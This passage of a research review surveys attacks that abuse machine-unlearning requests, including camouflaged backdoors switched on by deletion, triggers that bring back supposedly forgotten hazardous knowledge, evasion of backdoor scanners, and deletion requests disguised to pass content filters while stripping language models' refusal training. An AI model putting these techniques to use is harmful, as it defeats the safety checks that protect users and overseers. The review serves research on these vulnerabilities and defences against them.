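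averaged over many such networks. The synthetic images end up close to what is typical of the class, so an update that damages the model's knowledge of them also damages its knowledge of many real images.

The attacker does not need to know the model or the unlearning method. Ma and colleagues varied how much of the other training data the attacker knew and tested four approximate methods. One of them, amnesiac unlearning, records the weight changes from each batch of training data and later subtracts those that came from the deleted examples. This method was by far the most vulnerable on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on test images after the deletion.

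| Training data known to the attacker | Dataset and share deleted | Ordinary images deleted, all four methods | Condensed images deleted, amnesiac unlearning | Condensed images deleted, other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIFAR-10, 0.2% | 86–90% | 10% | 58–70% |
| 2% | CIFAR-10, 0.2% | 87–90% | 10% | 75–78% |
| None | Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 70–74% | 48% | 63–69% |

Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that deleting no more than 1% of the training data lowered accuracy by up to 50%, but their detailed results include a larger loss. With amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, deleting 100 condensed images left accuracy 76 points lower than deleting 100 ordinary images. The most realistic attacker is the one with no knowledge, who had to make the condensed images from a different public dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, this attacker lowered accuracy by an extra 22 points under amnesiac unlearning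 and by only 5 to 11 points under the other methods.

Most of the damage comes from approximate unlearning methods, which remove far more than the condensed images had added. In Ma and colleagues' own comparison, a CIFAR-10 model reached 89.7% accuracy when trained without the images and 89.5% when trained with them, so a provider that retrained from scratch after the request would lose almost no accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the loss of information that the model relied on.

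It is less clear whether the images would pass as an ordinary contributor's. Five automatic detectors caught none of them on CIFAR-10, while catching between 57.5% and 100% of standard poisoned images. But these tools look for traces of a backdoor or for examples with unusual internal features, and condensed images have neither. The team did not test whether human reviewers would notice the images. Condensed images tend to look like noisy composites, so a person who opened the files would probably question why anyone had contributed them. However, reviewers may never open them, because there would be only 100 among 50,000.

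An attacker can also contribute data and then withdraw it to activate a backdoor prepared during training. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) argues that filtering deletion requests is of limited use against this attack when all the deleted data are legitimate.

### Wrong answers with plausible reasoning

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, chose deletions to change both a reasoning model's answer and the intermediate steps it writes out first. If an attack changes only the answer, the steps may still support the correct one, and a reader can spot the mismatch.

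The team fine-tuned two open-weight reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They picked 20 sentences that the models classified correctly. For each one, they wrote a wrong answer with reasoning to support it, and calculated the gradient that would make this text more likely. They then looked for training examples whose unlearning would move the weights in a similar direction. Because long reasoning spreads the gradient thinly over many words, they put more emphasis on a small set of words that tend to steer the conclusion.

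The provider used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% to 5% of the training data. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was wrong and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the reasoning consistent with that answer. In one case, the unlearned model labeled a negative sentence positive and cited the word "superior" as evidence.

Chosen deletions beat random ones in every trial, and larger forget sets worked better. The most striking success rate, three times that of the random baseline at 5%, comes from a variant where the attacker added text to the deleted examples. A provider would block that variant by using its own copies of the examples. The version with unmodified training data was consistently weaker. Chen and colleagues call this version an "exact unlearning attack" because the data is unmodified, but the provider still used approximate unlearning.

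Results for ordinary language models suggest that an attacker can do serious damage just by choosing which data to have deleted. Mistral answered TOFU's questions about fictional authors before and after unlearning. With one of the unlearning methods, its answers to the targeted questions lost nearly all their overlap with the correct text when the deletions were chosen to do harm, compared with about 38% when they were random.

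Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the model or its training data. They report transfer scores as high as 0.94 between different models. Each score is a success rate divided by the highest success rate, so if the highest were 30%, a score of 0.94 would mean about 28%. In this test the provider unlearned examples from the attacker's own collection of Twitter posts, which had not been used to train the target model. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work against a provider that deletes only genuine training data.

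### Requests that arrive one at a time

Most of these attackers submit all their deletions at once. A provider normally handles requests as they come in, and each update changes the effect of the next. Zhao and colleagues simulated a stream of 300 requests to add, delete or modify training examples. For each request, the attacker saw the request and the current model, then decided whether to interfere, and could not change that decision later. The attacker used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from the results of its actions, to move the model towards a harmful target model with as few interventions as possible.

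The model's weights moved steadily closer to the target. Random interference had little effect, and a few well-timed interventions achieved nearly as much as interfering with every request. But this attacker owned no training data and tampered with other people's requests, for instance by turning a deletion into a slight modification. That would require control of the request system, which a dishonest employee might have but an ordinary user would not. The team also measured success by the distance between the model's weights and the target, so the results do not show how many more mistakes users would see.

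An ordinary user can still wait for an updated model, query it, and decide what to delete next. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call such requests adaptive because they depend on what the provider has already published. People may make adaptive requests in good faith. For example, if security researchers showed that a model revealed certain people's personal details, many of those people would presumably ask for deletion.

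Adaptive requests can break a guarantee that holds for any sequence of deletions fixed in advance. SISA splits the training data at random, and its guarantee assumes that deletions are chosen independently of the split. Someone who has seen the resulting model's answers can infer something about the split and use it to choose deletions.

Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which every training example appears twice. The provider splits the data into three pieces and builds a lookup table from each. A table gives the right label for any example in its piece and no answer for anything else. The three tables vote, and at least two must agree. The system therefore labels an example correctly only if its two copies landed in different pieces, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

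With 300 distinct examples, the system gets about 200 right. The attacker asks to delete both copies of those 200. For the 100 examples that remain, both copies are in the same piece, so only one table can vote for the right label and the system gets every one wrong. Retraining from scratch would split the data afresh and get about 67 of the 100 right. The attacker needs only the system's answers, and the provider follows its unlearning procedure correctly. Gupta and colleagues also built a practical attack of this kind against SISA on three image datasets.

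Their repair uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one input can affect what an observer sees. It usually protects the people in a dataset. Here it protects the random draws that the provider made during training, such as which piece each example went to. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two lists of draws that differ in one place, and $M(r)$ everything that the provider has published so far. For every set $O$ of possible publications, the provider must ensure that

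$$\Pr\big(M(r) \in O\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big(M(r') \in O\big) + \delta$$

A provider can do this by adding noise to the votes before it publishes an answer. Requesters then learn very little about the split, so their choices barely depend on it. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for fixed sequences then extends to adaptive ones, with somewhat weaker bounds. The privacy limit has to cover the whole history of published answers, so it becomes harder to maintain the longer the service runs. In their experiments, less noise than the proof requires defeated their attacks with little loss of accuracy.

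Unlearning methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request arrives, don't need this repair, because past answers reveal nothing that a requester could exploit in this way. The repair is also meant only to keep the unlearned model close to a retrained one. An attacker who deletes the most influential examples would harm the retrained model too.

### Deletions that force retraining

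In a slow-down attack, the deletion of planted examples triggers full retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) tested one in *Hard to Forget*, against a certified unlearning method for linear models. The provider keeps a running upper bound $B$ on the error from its quick updates, and each deletion adds to it:

$$B \leftarrow B + \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

Here $X$ contains the remaining training data, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the type of error being minimised. When $B$ passes a set limit, the provider retrains from scratch and the bound returns to zero. The attacker contributes examples altered slightly so that removing them makes $\Delta\theta$ large. These examples are in the training set, so the later requests to delete them are valid.

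The team counted how many deletions the provider could handle with quick updates before it had to retrain. On a task that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the attack cut the average from 132 to about 8. The average fell by 67% to 79% on three other datasets, which covered all ten digits, clothing and human movement. In one setting, every altered example triggered retraining immediately. Accuracy before the deletions was almost the same with and without the attack, so a provider checking only accuracy would have had no warning.

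Marchant and colleagues cite an estimate that full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. At that ratio, the attack on the 3s and 8s would make the average deletion take about 13 times as long. The attacker had to know the type of model but did not need the provider's training data, since similar data from another source worked about as well.

A provider could make the model less sensitive to individual examples, though this would reduce its accuracy somewhat. In the most resistant setting Marchant and colleagues tried, the attack reduced the average number of deletions the provider handled between retrainings from 1,640 to 512. The provider could also use a method that never retrains and always takes the same number of steps. This would keep the amount of computation fixed, but they warn that the altered examples might then leave the data only partly erased or the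 model in an unpredictable state. They tested only logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and described certified unlearning for deep neural networks as unsolved at the time.

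## Backdoors that a deletion request switches on

An attacker who contributes training data can plant a backdoor and later activate it with a deletion request. The attacker submits two sets of examples. The first set is poison that teaches the model the backdoor. The second, which researchers call camouflage, teaches the model to ignore the trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant while the provider tests and releases the model. Once the provider deletes the camouflage at the attacker's request, the backdoor starts to work.

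The attacker can therefore choose when the harm begins. Ordinary poison takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model, which is probably when the provider is watching most closely. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) imagine a social media platform whose model labels images as safe or unsafe. An attacker poisons the training data so that a deletion request will make the model approve one damaging picture of a politician, then sends the request shortly before an election.

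### How the examples cancel out

Suppose a model has an internal score for the trigger and misbehaves when the score is above 1. The attacker contributes 100 poisoned examples that each add 0.02 to the score, and 95 cancelling examples that each subtract 0.02:

$$100 \times 0.02 - 95 \times 0.02 = 0.1$$

The model behaves normally even if someone tests it with the trigger. Once the provider deletes the cancelling examples, the score rises to 2.0 and the backdoor works. The attacker doesn't need to withdraw all 95, since 46 deletions take the score above 1. Imperfect unlearning may be enough too. If it removed only 80% of each cancelling example's effect, the score would still reach 1.62.

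Real training rarely adds up so neatly, but Di and colleagues describe a case in which the cancellation is exact. A model $f$ sorts images into two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and its training error on an image $x$ is $-y f(x)$. For every poisoned image, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label. The two errors sum to

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

whatever the model's weights are. Training with both sets therefore gives the same model as training with neither. This version is easy to catch, because the provider could simply discard any image that appears with both labels.

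### Retraining completes the attack

Exact unlearning offers no protection when the cancelling data was all that hid the poison. Let the training set consist of clean data $D_c$, poison $P$ and cancelling examples $K$. If the provider deletes $K$ exactly, the result follows the same distribution as

$$A(D_c \cup P)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure. This is just an ordinary poisoned model. The guarantee covers the data that someone asked to delete, and nobody asked to delete $P$. A provider with contribution records could remove the requester's other data as well, which would take the score in the example to zero.

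*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) measured a related failure, which occurs when a provider tries to remove poison after finding only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining without the identified examples removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the model relearned the trigger from the undiscovered ones. An approximate method designed for this situation removed 93.72%.

### Changing the label of one image

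Di and colleagues tested camouflage against a provider that retrains from scratch. The attacker wanted the model to mislabel one test image. The attacker slightly altered some training images, leaving their labels correct, so that training on them pushed the model towards the wrong label for that image. The attacker then altered a second set of images, from the target's true class, to cancel that effect. An attempt succeeded only if the model labelled the target correctly before the second set was deleted and wrongly afterwards.

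About 70% of attempts succeeded against a linear model that separated animals from machines in CIFAR-10. The poison made up 0.2% of the training set and the camouflage made up 0.4%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Results were more mixed for neural networks that sorted the same images into ten classes. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four network designs, but only about 30% of the time in two others.

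On two small subsets of ImageNet, the full attack succeeded in only about 20% to 38% of attempts, although the attacker had altered about 13% of the training images. Di and colleagues do not find the low rates reassuring, because an attacker can rehearse privately and submit only a version that worked. At a 20% success rate, ten rehearsals give roughly a 90% chance of finding a version that works. But a rehearsal helps only if the provider's training turns out much the same way. The attacker in these tests knew the model's design and could calculate gradients on a trained copy, for example by having the provider's training data. The attack also transferred to other designs.

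### Adding a trigger

A backdoor with a trigger is more useful to an attacker because it can work on any image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) were early to combine triggers with camouflage, in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) then developed a version, in *UBA-Inf*, that also works with approximate unlearning and without access to the provider's model.

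In this attack, the cancelling images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which trains the model to ignore the trigger. The attacker strengthens this effect by making small changes to the pixels, guided by estimates of each image's influence on the backdoor. The attacker calculates these estimates using a publicly available model in place of the provider's.

The team planted 400 poisoned and 200 cancelling images in CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, rose from 21.94% before the deletion to 100% after the provider retrained without the cancelling images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93%. With SISA, an exact deletion method, the success rate was 99.9% or more. With two approximate methods it was 80% and 84%, probably because they left some of the cancelling effect in the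 weights. These two methods also lowered accuracy by about 3 or 4 points.

With a 22% success rate, the backdoor is not fully dormant, but a provider who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate directly. The team tested Neural Cleanse, a scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags any class whose anomaly index is below −2. The index was −4.82 for an ordinary backdoor and −0.75 for the camouflaged one, so the scanner missed the camouflaged backdoor. Two filters that look for suspicious training examples caught only about 10% of the poisoned images while the camouflage was present.

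The same scanner detected the backdoor after retraining, when the index was back at −4.82. Further fine-tuning then cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 10%. Both defences did much worse against a different trigger design, which the scanner missed and which still worked about 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Even so, the attacker gains most from camouflage if the provider tests the model less carefully after a deletion than before release. If the provider only removes deleted data when it trains its next model, and tests that model from the beginning, the attacker gains little from hiding the backdoor in the old one.

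Camouflage also helps attackers when a service keeps training its model on new data, because an ordinary backdoor weakens as clean examples arrive. In the team's CIFAR-10 test, its success rate fell below 50% within about 20 passes through the training data. A deletion request revived the backdoor, and its success rate then stayed above 50% for about 80 passes.

In the attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), every planted image is correctly labelled, and camouflage images cancel the backdoor's effect until they are deleted. Control tests suggest that the strong activation after deletion came mainly from removing what the model had learned from the camouflage images, rather than from general damage to the model. The tests compared deleting the camouflage images with deleting equally many random clean images and with an update based on the camouflage images' unaltered originals.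 Without any camouflage images, the backdoor already worked before the deletion.

Later work has reduced what the attacker needs or extended the attack to other kinds of training. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both sets of examples without access to the provider's model. *BadFU* (2025) makes the attacker one of the participants in federated learning. *UBA-ORL* (2026) applies the attack to offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act from recorded experience.

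### Deleting only clean data

The attacker can also plant a weak backdoor and make it effective by requesting the deletion of clean examples. Suppose the trigger adds 0.5 to the score of the wrong class, while an image's real features add 0.8 to the score of the right one. The model still classifies the image correctly. If unlearning reduces the contribution of the real features from 0.8 to 0.4, the model chooses the wrong class, even though the trigger still adds only 0.5.

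Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, tested an attack in which someone poisons a few images with a faint trigger, then requests deletions that amplify it. The attacker can choose any of the images they contributed, so the request could include poisoned ones. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* restricts the request to clean images. The attacker first spreads a weak signal over several classes, and the deletions then amplify it. Checks on the forget set find nothing wrong because the deleted images are clean.

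The table compares the camouflage attack by Huang, Mao and Zhong with the one by Liu, Wang and colleagues. The ranges for the second attack depend on how much of the training data the attacker contributed.

| Attack and unlearning method | What the attacker needs beforehand | Poison | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Mao and Zhong, CIFAR-10, retraining | 600 planted images, similar data and a substitute model | 400 images | 21.9% | 100% |
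| Huang, Mao and Zhong, CIFAR-10, two approximate methods | The same | 400 images | 21.9% | 80–84% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one approximate method | 10–50% of the training data and full knowledge of the model | 0.5% | 23.0% | 45–71% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, one approximate method | The same | 1% | 37.4% | 58–86% |

The attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues requires the attacker to contribute an unusually large share of the training data. Even the attacker with the smallest share supplied 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and asked to delete at least 800. The most successful attacker contributed half the training set, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.8% to 79.4% after the deletion, a loss most providers would notice. When the attacker lacked access to the model and worked from an imitation of it, success rates ranged from 49% to 77%.

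Retraining probably helps more against these attacks than against camouflage. If a provider removes 2% of its clean images and retrains, the model should learn almost the same things from the rest. But retraining may not stop the attack completely. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested SISA, and their chosen deletions still worked better than random ones, though the poison share was 3%, well above the 0.5% to 1% in their main tests.

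Another attack uses no poisoned data. The attacker searches for a faint trigger and a set of deletions at the same time. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random trigger and random deletions. The comparison does not show how much the deletions contributed, because a trigger found by searching might have fooled the original model too. Stronger unlearning did raise the success rate, so the deletions probably contributed something. The attack still succeeded about 75% of the time when honest requests from other users made up 60% of the deleted examples, although that attacker had contributed 40% of the training data.

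### Deleting the evidence

A deletion request can also turn a backdoor off. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, describe an attacker who uses a working backdoor and then asks the provider to delete some of the poison, so that an investigator finds a model that behaves normally. They call this a revocable backdoor.

To make the trigger easy to unlearn, the attacker trains a local copy of the model with the backdoor, simulates the deletion, and adjusts the trigger so that it works before the deletion and fails afterwards. The attacker must be able to alter training images without changing their labels, and needs data and a model similar to the provider's. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and later asked for 250 of them to be deleted.

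The backdoor's success rate fell from 98.36% before the deletion to 25.12% with one approximate method and 4.42% with another. Accuracy also fell, from 94.34% to 90.05% and 82.93% respectively, so the method that weakened the backdoor more also left a more obvious sign of a change. Some of the effect was unrelated to the special trigger, since the same methods reduced the success rate of an existing backdoor from a similar starting level to 45.97% and 17.56%.

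Song and colleagues overstate the effect of the deletion when they say it thoroughly erases the traces of the attack. A trigger that no longer works may still leave signs in the weights, and 2,250 poisoned images remain in the training set. Retraining from scratch would probably bring the backdoor back, since the attack reached a success rate of 89.93% in a separate test at a poisoning rate of only 3%. An investigator could therefore recover evidence by retraining, if the company had kept the data. Exact unlearning would probably make this attack fail, although it completes a camouflage attack.

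### Clean data that activates poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, whereas in camouflage it weakens one. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

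They added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for users without names. The newly trained model then answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Extra training steps did not explain the change, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. Training attributes German to the task because the task is the larger feature and needs a smaller adjustment. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

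$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

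The effect depends on whether the clean examples contain the trigger. In the attack by Huang, Mao and Zhong, the cancelling images contain the trigger and have correct labels, so they weaken the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. The clean lists don't contain the trigger, and they make the link clearer by showing what happens without it.

The same pattern appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. At first, the patch made the classifier mistake other digits for 7 in 9.8% of cases. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rate rose to 60.5%.

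In a third experiment, the team trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that asked for such behaviour. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7%. These are the highest rates from each training run, so the final rates could be lower.

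None of these experiments involved a deletion request, but their results are a problem for providers who test each contribution separately. Poison that does nothing on its own could become active when the provider mixes it with clean data. In the German experiment, about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough. The attacker would also need the provider's base model to write the lists, since this kind of hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same weights. The bird-name experiment in the same paper worked without a shared model. Training on old-fashioned bird names made the model adopt a 19th-century persona, but it did so reliably only after the team added modern names.

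The clean data usually has to resemble the poisoned data. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The language experiments also used only two small models, and almost all of these experiments used LoRA instead of updating the whole model.

### A trigger planted by the party doing the unlearning

The requesters so far have been dishonest, but the party that carries out an honest request can cheat too. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a provider or contractor who claims to have removed some knowledge from a language model but has planted a trigger that brings it back. This attacker does not need to contribute training data or wait for a deletion request, but must control the model, the forget set and the unlearning procedure. An attacker with that much control could also install a backdoor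 by editing the weights directly.

The updater adds a trigger to copies of some examples in the forget set. During unlearning, the model learns to fail on the ordinary examples and to keep answering correctly on the copies with the trigger. The team poisoned 10% of the forget set and tested the result on a benchmark in which a model must forget books. One of the benchmark's scores measures how closely the model can reproduce the books' text.

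| Model | Text score without the trigger | Text score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.70 | 99.70 |
| After honest unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After dishonest unlearning | 0.02 | 90.71 |

Someone who checked the model without knowing the trigger would conclude that it had forgotten the books. The model was also about as useful on other questions as the honestly unlearned version. On questions about the books' content, the trigger raised the backdoored model's score from 24.42 to 55.52, above the original model's score of about 46. The updater had trained the model on correct answers to triggered questions, so it may have learned some of the material better than before.

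The team then tested models on questions about hazardous biology. One model originally answered 67.14% correctly. After dishonest unlearning, it scored 31.58% without the trigger and 58.13% with it. A different unlearning method produced a weaker backdoor, and the model scored 38.65% with the trigger. These results matter most for open-weight models, because people may download a supposedly safer version from a publisher they cannot check.

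The trigger worked best at the beginning of a prompt. Language models tend to attend disproportionately to the first few words, even when those words mean little. When Shang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to these early positions, the text score with the trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14, but the score on questions about the books fell only to 40.77. Much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge was therefore still available.

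## Deletion requests that weaken refusal training

A deletion request can weaken a model's safety training, at least in the laboratory. If a provider runs approximate unlearning on whatever text a requester sends, the requester can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests but leave it about as capable at other tasks. The effect was large in small open-weight models and much smaller in a commercial model, where the researchers had to use a stand-in for the deletion channel. There are no public reports of anyone doing this to a deployed service.

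### Why refusals are easy to unlearn

A language model gets most of its knowledge of chemistry or computer security from its initial training text. Later, refusal training teaches it to respond to certain requests with a refusal, usually an apology and a short explanation, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Because a refusal is a learned pattern of words, an unlearning update can make it less likely, just as it can with a passage from a novel.

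Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, a harmful answer 1.5% of the time and something useless 0.5% of the time. An update then makes refusals 1,000 times less likely relative to the other two responses. The chance of a harmful answer becomes

$$\frac{0.015}{0.98/1000 + 0.015 + 0.005} \approx 0.71$$

The update suppresses refusals, which had left other responses to harmful requests with little probability, but it teaches the model nothing harmful. Answers to ordinary questions barely change because a refusal was already very unlikely.

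Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found signs of this inside a model, although they studied ordinary fine-tuning and not unlearning. Training Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. The team then took a version with extra safety training and compared, layer by layer, its highest score for a word that starts a refusal with its highest score for a word that starts a compliant answer:

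$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the two lists of opening words, and $z_t$ is the score of word $t$. The model tends to refuse when $m$ is positive at the last layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. The model apparently still detected that the request was harmful.

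The team also restored 96.9% of the original margin by copying the final layer's activity from the model before fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model chooses its next word directly from that layer. In a simpler and more convincing test, the team started the model's answer with an apology, and the harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% with no change to the weights. In a version with less safety training, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

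In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) also weakened refusals in 16 models, three of them commercial, by fine-tuning them on harmless-looking data. The models' safety scores fell by about 50 points on average.

### The attack on two small models

In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether deletion requests could weaken refusal training. Their attacker can send prompts, read answers and submit text for deletion, but does not know which unlearning method the provider uses. The provider unlearns the text it receives.

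The team tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). Each forget set held about 500 examples designed to make the model unlearn its refusals. The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, subtraction of a task vector, and direct preference optimisation. For the last, the team used the forget set as the rejected answers and encyclopedia text as the preferred ones.

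The harmful-response rate in the table is the share of the model's responses that a safety classifier labelled unsafe when the model was given 300 harmful prompts from a test called Hex-PHI. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

| Model and unlearning method | Harmful-response rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 7.3% | 55.3 |
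| Llama, direct preference optimisation | 61.3% | 54.6 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 67.0% | 53.9 |
| Llama, task vector | 32.0% | 55.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 42.7% | 54.8 |
| Phi, before unlearning | 5.0% | 59.4 |
| Phi, direct preference optimisation | 77.3% | 57.6 |
| Phi, negative preference optimisation | 75.7% | 58.5 |
| Phi, task vector | 25.0% | 57.0 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 35.0%, about half of it broken text | 59.1 |

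The rate of harmful responses rose under every method, and general ability never fell by more than 2.4 points. For Llama, the rate rose in all ten of the test's categories. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 193.5-fold increase, comes from a second set of 4,948 prompts, on which Phi's rate went from 0.4% to 77.4%. The multiple is so large mainly because Phi's initial rate was close to zero.

After negative preference optimisation, Llama gave the submitted text only 8% of its original probability. A provider that checked whether the model had forgotten the text and still did well on general tests would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

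Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Song and colleagues adjusted the unlearning strength for each model so that it forgot the text without losing much ability. A real requester can't choose that strength, and a provider that used a weaker update would presumably see less damage. The provider also made no attempt to protect refusals, since none of the four methods included examples of them in the data to keep.

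The researchers call a provider that accepts every request the worst case, though they think a company running a private model for trusted staff might do so. They also disguised the requests as ordinary deletions. Most of the disguised requests passed automatic content filters and still raised the rate of harmful responses.

As with other requests to delete data the model never saw, a provider that retrained from scratch would avoid the damage.

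### Smaller, repeated and diluted requests

Five hundred examples is a lot for one person to submit, so the team tried smaller requests, leaving out gradient ascent because it produced so much broken text. With 50 examples, the harmful-response rate still rose about five-fold on average. For Llama, which started at 7.3%, a five-fold rise would be about 36%.

An attacker could also send small requests one after another. When the provider unlearned successive batches of 30 examples, the harmful-response rate tended to climb with each batch. By the seventh batch, after 210 examples, the Llama model unlearned with task vectors had collapsed, with its general ability score down from 55.3 to 18.5. The sudden jump in its harmful-response rate is therefore partly due to the collapse, which a provider would notice quickly. The team did not report a collapse under the two preference-based methods.

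A busy provider would probably process many people's requests together, which mixes the attacker's examples with honest ones. The team simulated the honest requests with passages from the *Harry Potter* novels. Even with ten passages for every malicious example, the harmful-response rate rose 6.2-fold on average. Dilution probably fails because the novels have little to do with refusals, so unlearning them changes other behaviour without counteracting the malicious part of the update.

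### Broken text counted as harmful

Gradient ascent often left the models unable to answer harmful prompts coherently. In one example, the model repeated the word "as" over and over, and the safety classifier labelled the response unsafe.

This is probably because gradient ascent has no lower bound, so it keeps pushing down the probability of a refusal long after the model has stopped refusing. It also doesn't train the model to produce any other response instead. In the worked example, the update left the balance between harmful and useless answers unchanged, but a strong gradient ascent update can also change that balance. The general tests missed the broken text because it appeared only in response to harmful prompts, where the model would have used the words it had unlearned.

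Song and colleagues checked the flagged responses by hand and found that 48.6% of Phi's were broken. If that share applies to Hex-PHI, Phi gave coherent harmful answers about 18% of the time instead of 35%, which is still well above the original 5%. The correction matters more for some of the disguised requests. In one case the classifier flagged 67.7% of Phi's responses, but 95.1% of those were broken, which leaves a rate of about 3%, lower than before the attack.

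The paper reasonably excludes the worst-affected gradient ascent results from its comparisons. An attacker who wanted harmful answers would get less from a provider that used gradient ascent, but the provider's model would sometimes produce nonsense.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the deletion-request attack on a larger open-weight model. The nearest evidence comes from Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. Acting as developers who wanted a model to be less restrictive in one area, they deliberately removed refusals from two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using negative preference optimisation, and measured the effects in other areas.

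Unlearning refusals of general safety requests also removed many refusals about cybersecurity and bias. The team then repeated the run with a retain set that included refusals from the other areas. The table gives the share of test prompts each model refused and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model and test | Before | Safety refusals unlearned | The same, with other refusals retained |
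|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral, bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, safety (the target) | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

The loss on MMLU is small partly because the team kept only versions of the models whose score on a sample of MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. The results still show that refusals can collapse before general knowledge does. Unlearning one kind of refusal can also weaken others, though the effect is smaller for some kinds than for others. When the team unlearned only Qwen's cybersecurity refusals, the model's safety refusal rate fell from 98% to 91%.

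Retaining refusals from the other areas restored all of Mistral's lost cybersecurity refusals but fewer than a third of its lost bias refusals. The experiment deliberately left out refusals of the kind under attack, but a provider facing a malicious request would want to retain every kind.

There is also some evidence from other unlearning methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes one that can remove a model's refusals along with the knowledge it targets.

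### The GPT-4o test

Song and colleagues also tried their attack on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o, using the company's fine-tuning service as a stand-in for a deletion channel. A customer of this service uploads preferred and rejected answers, and OpenAI trains a copy of the model on them.

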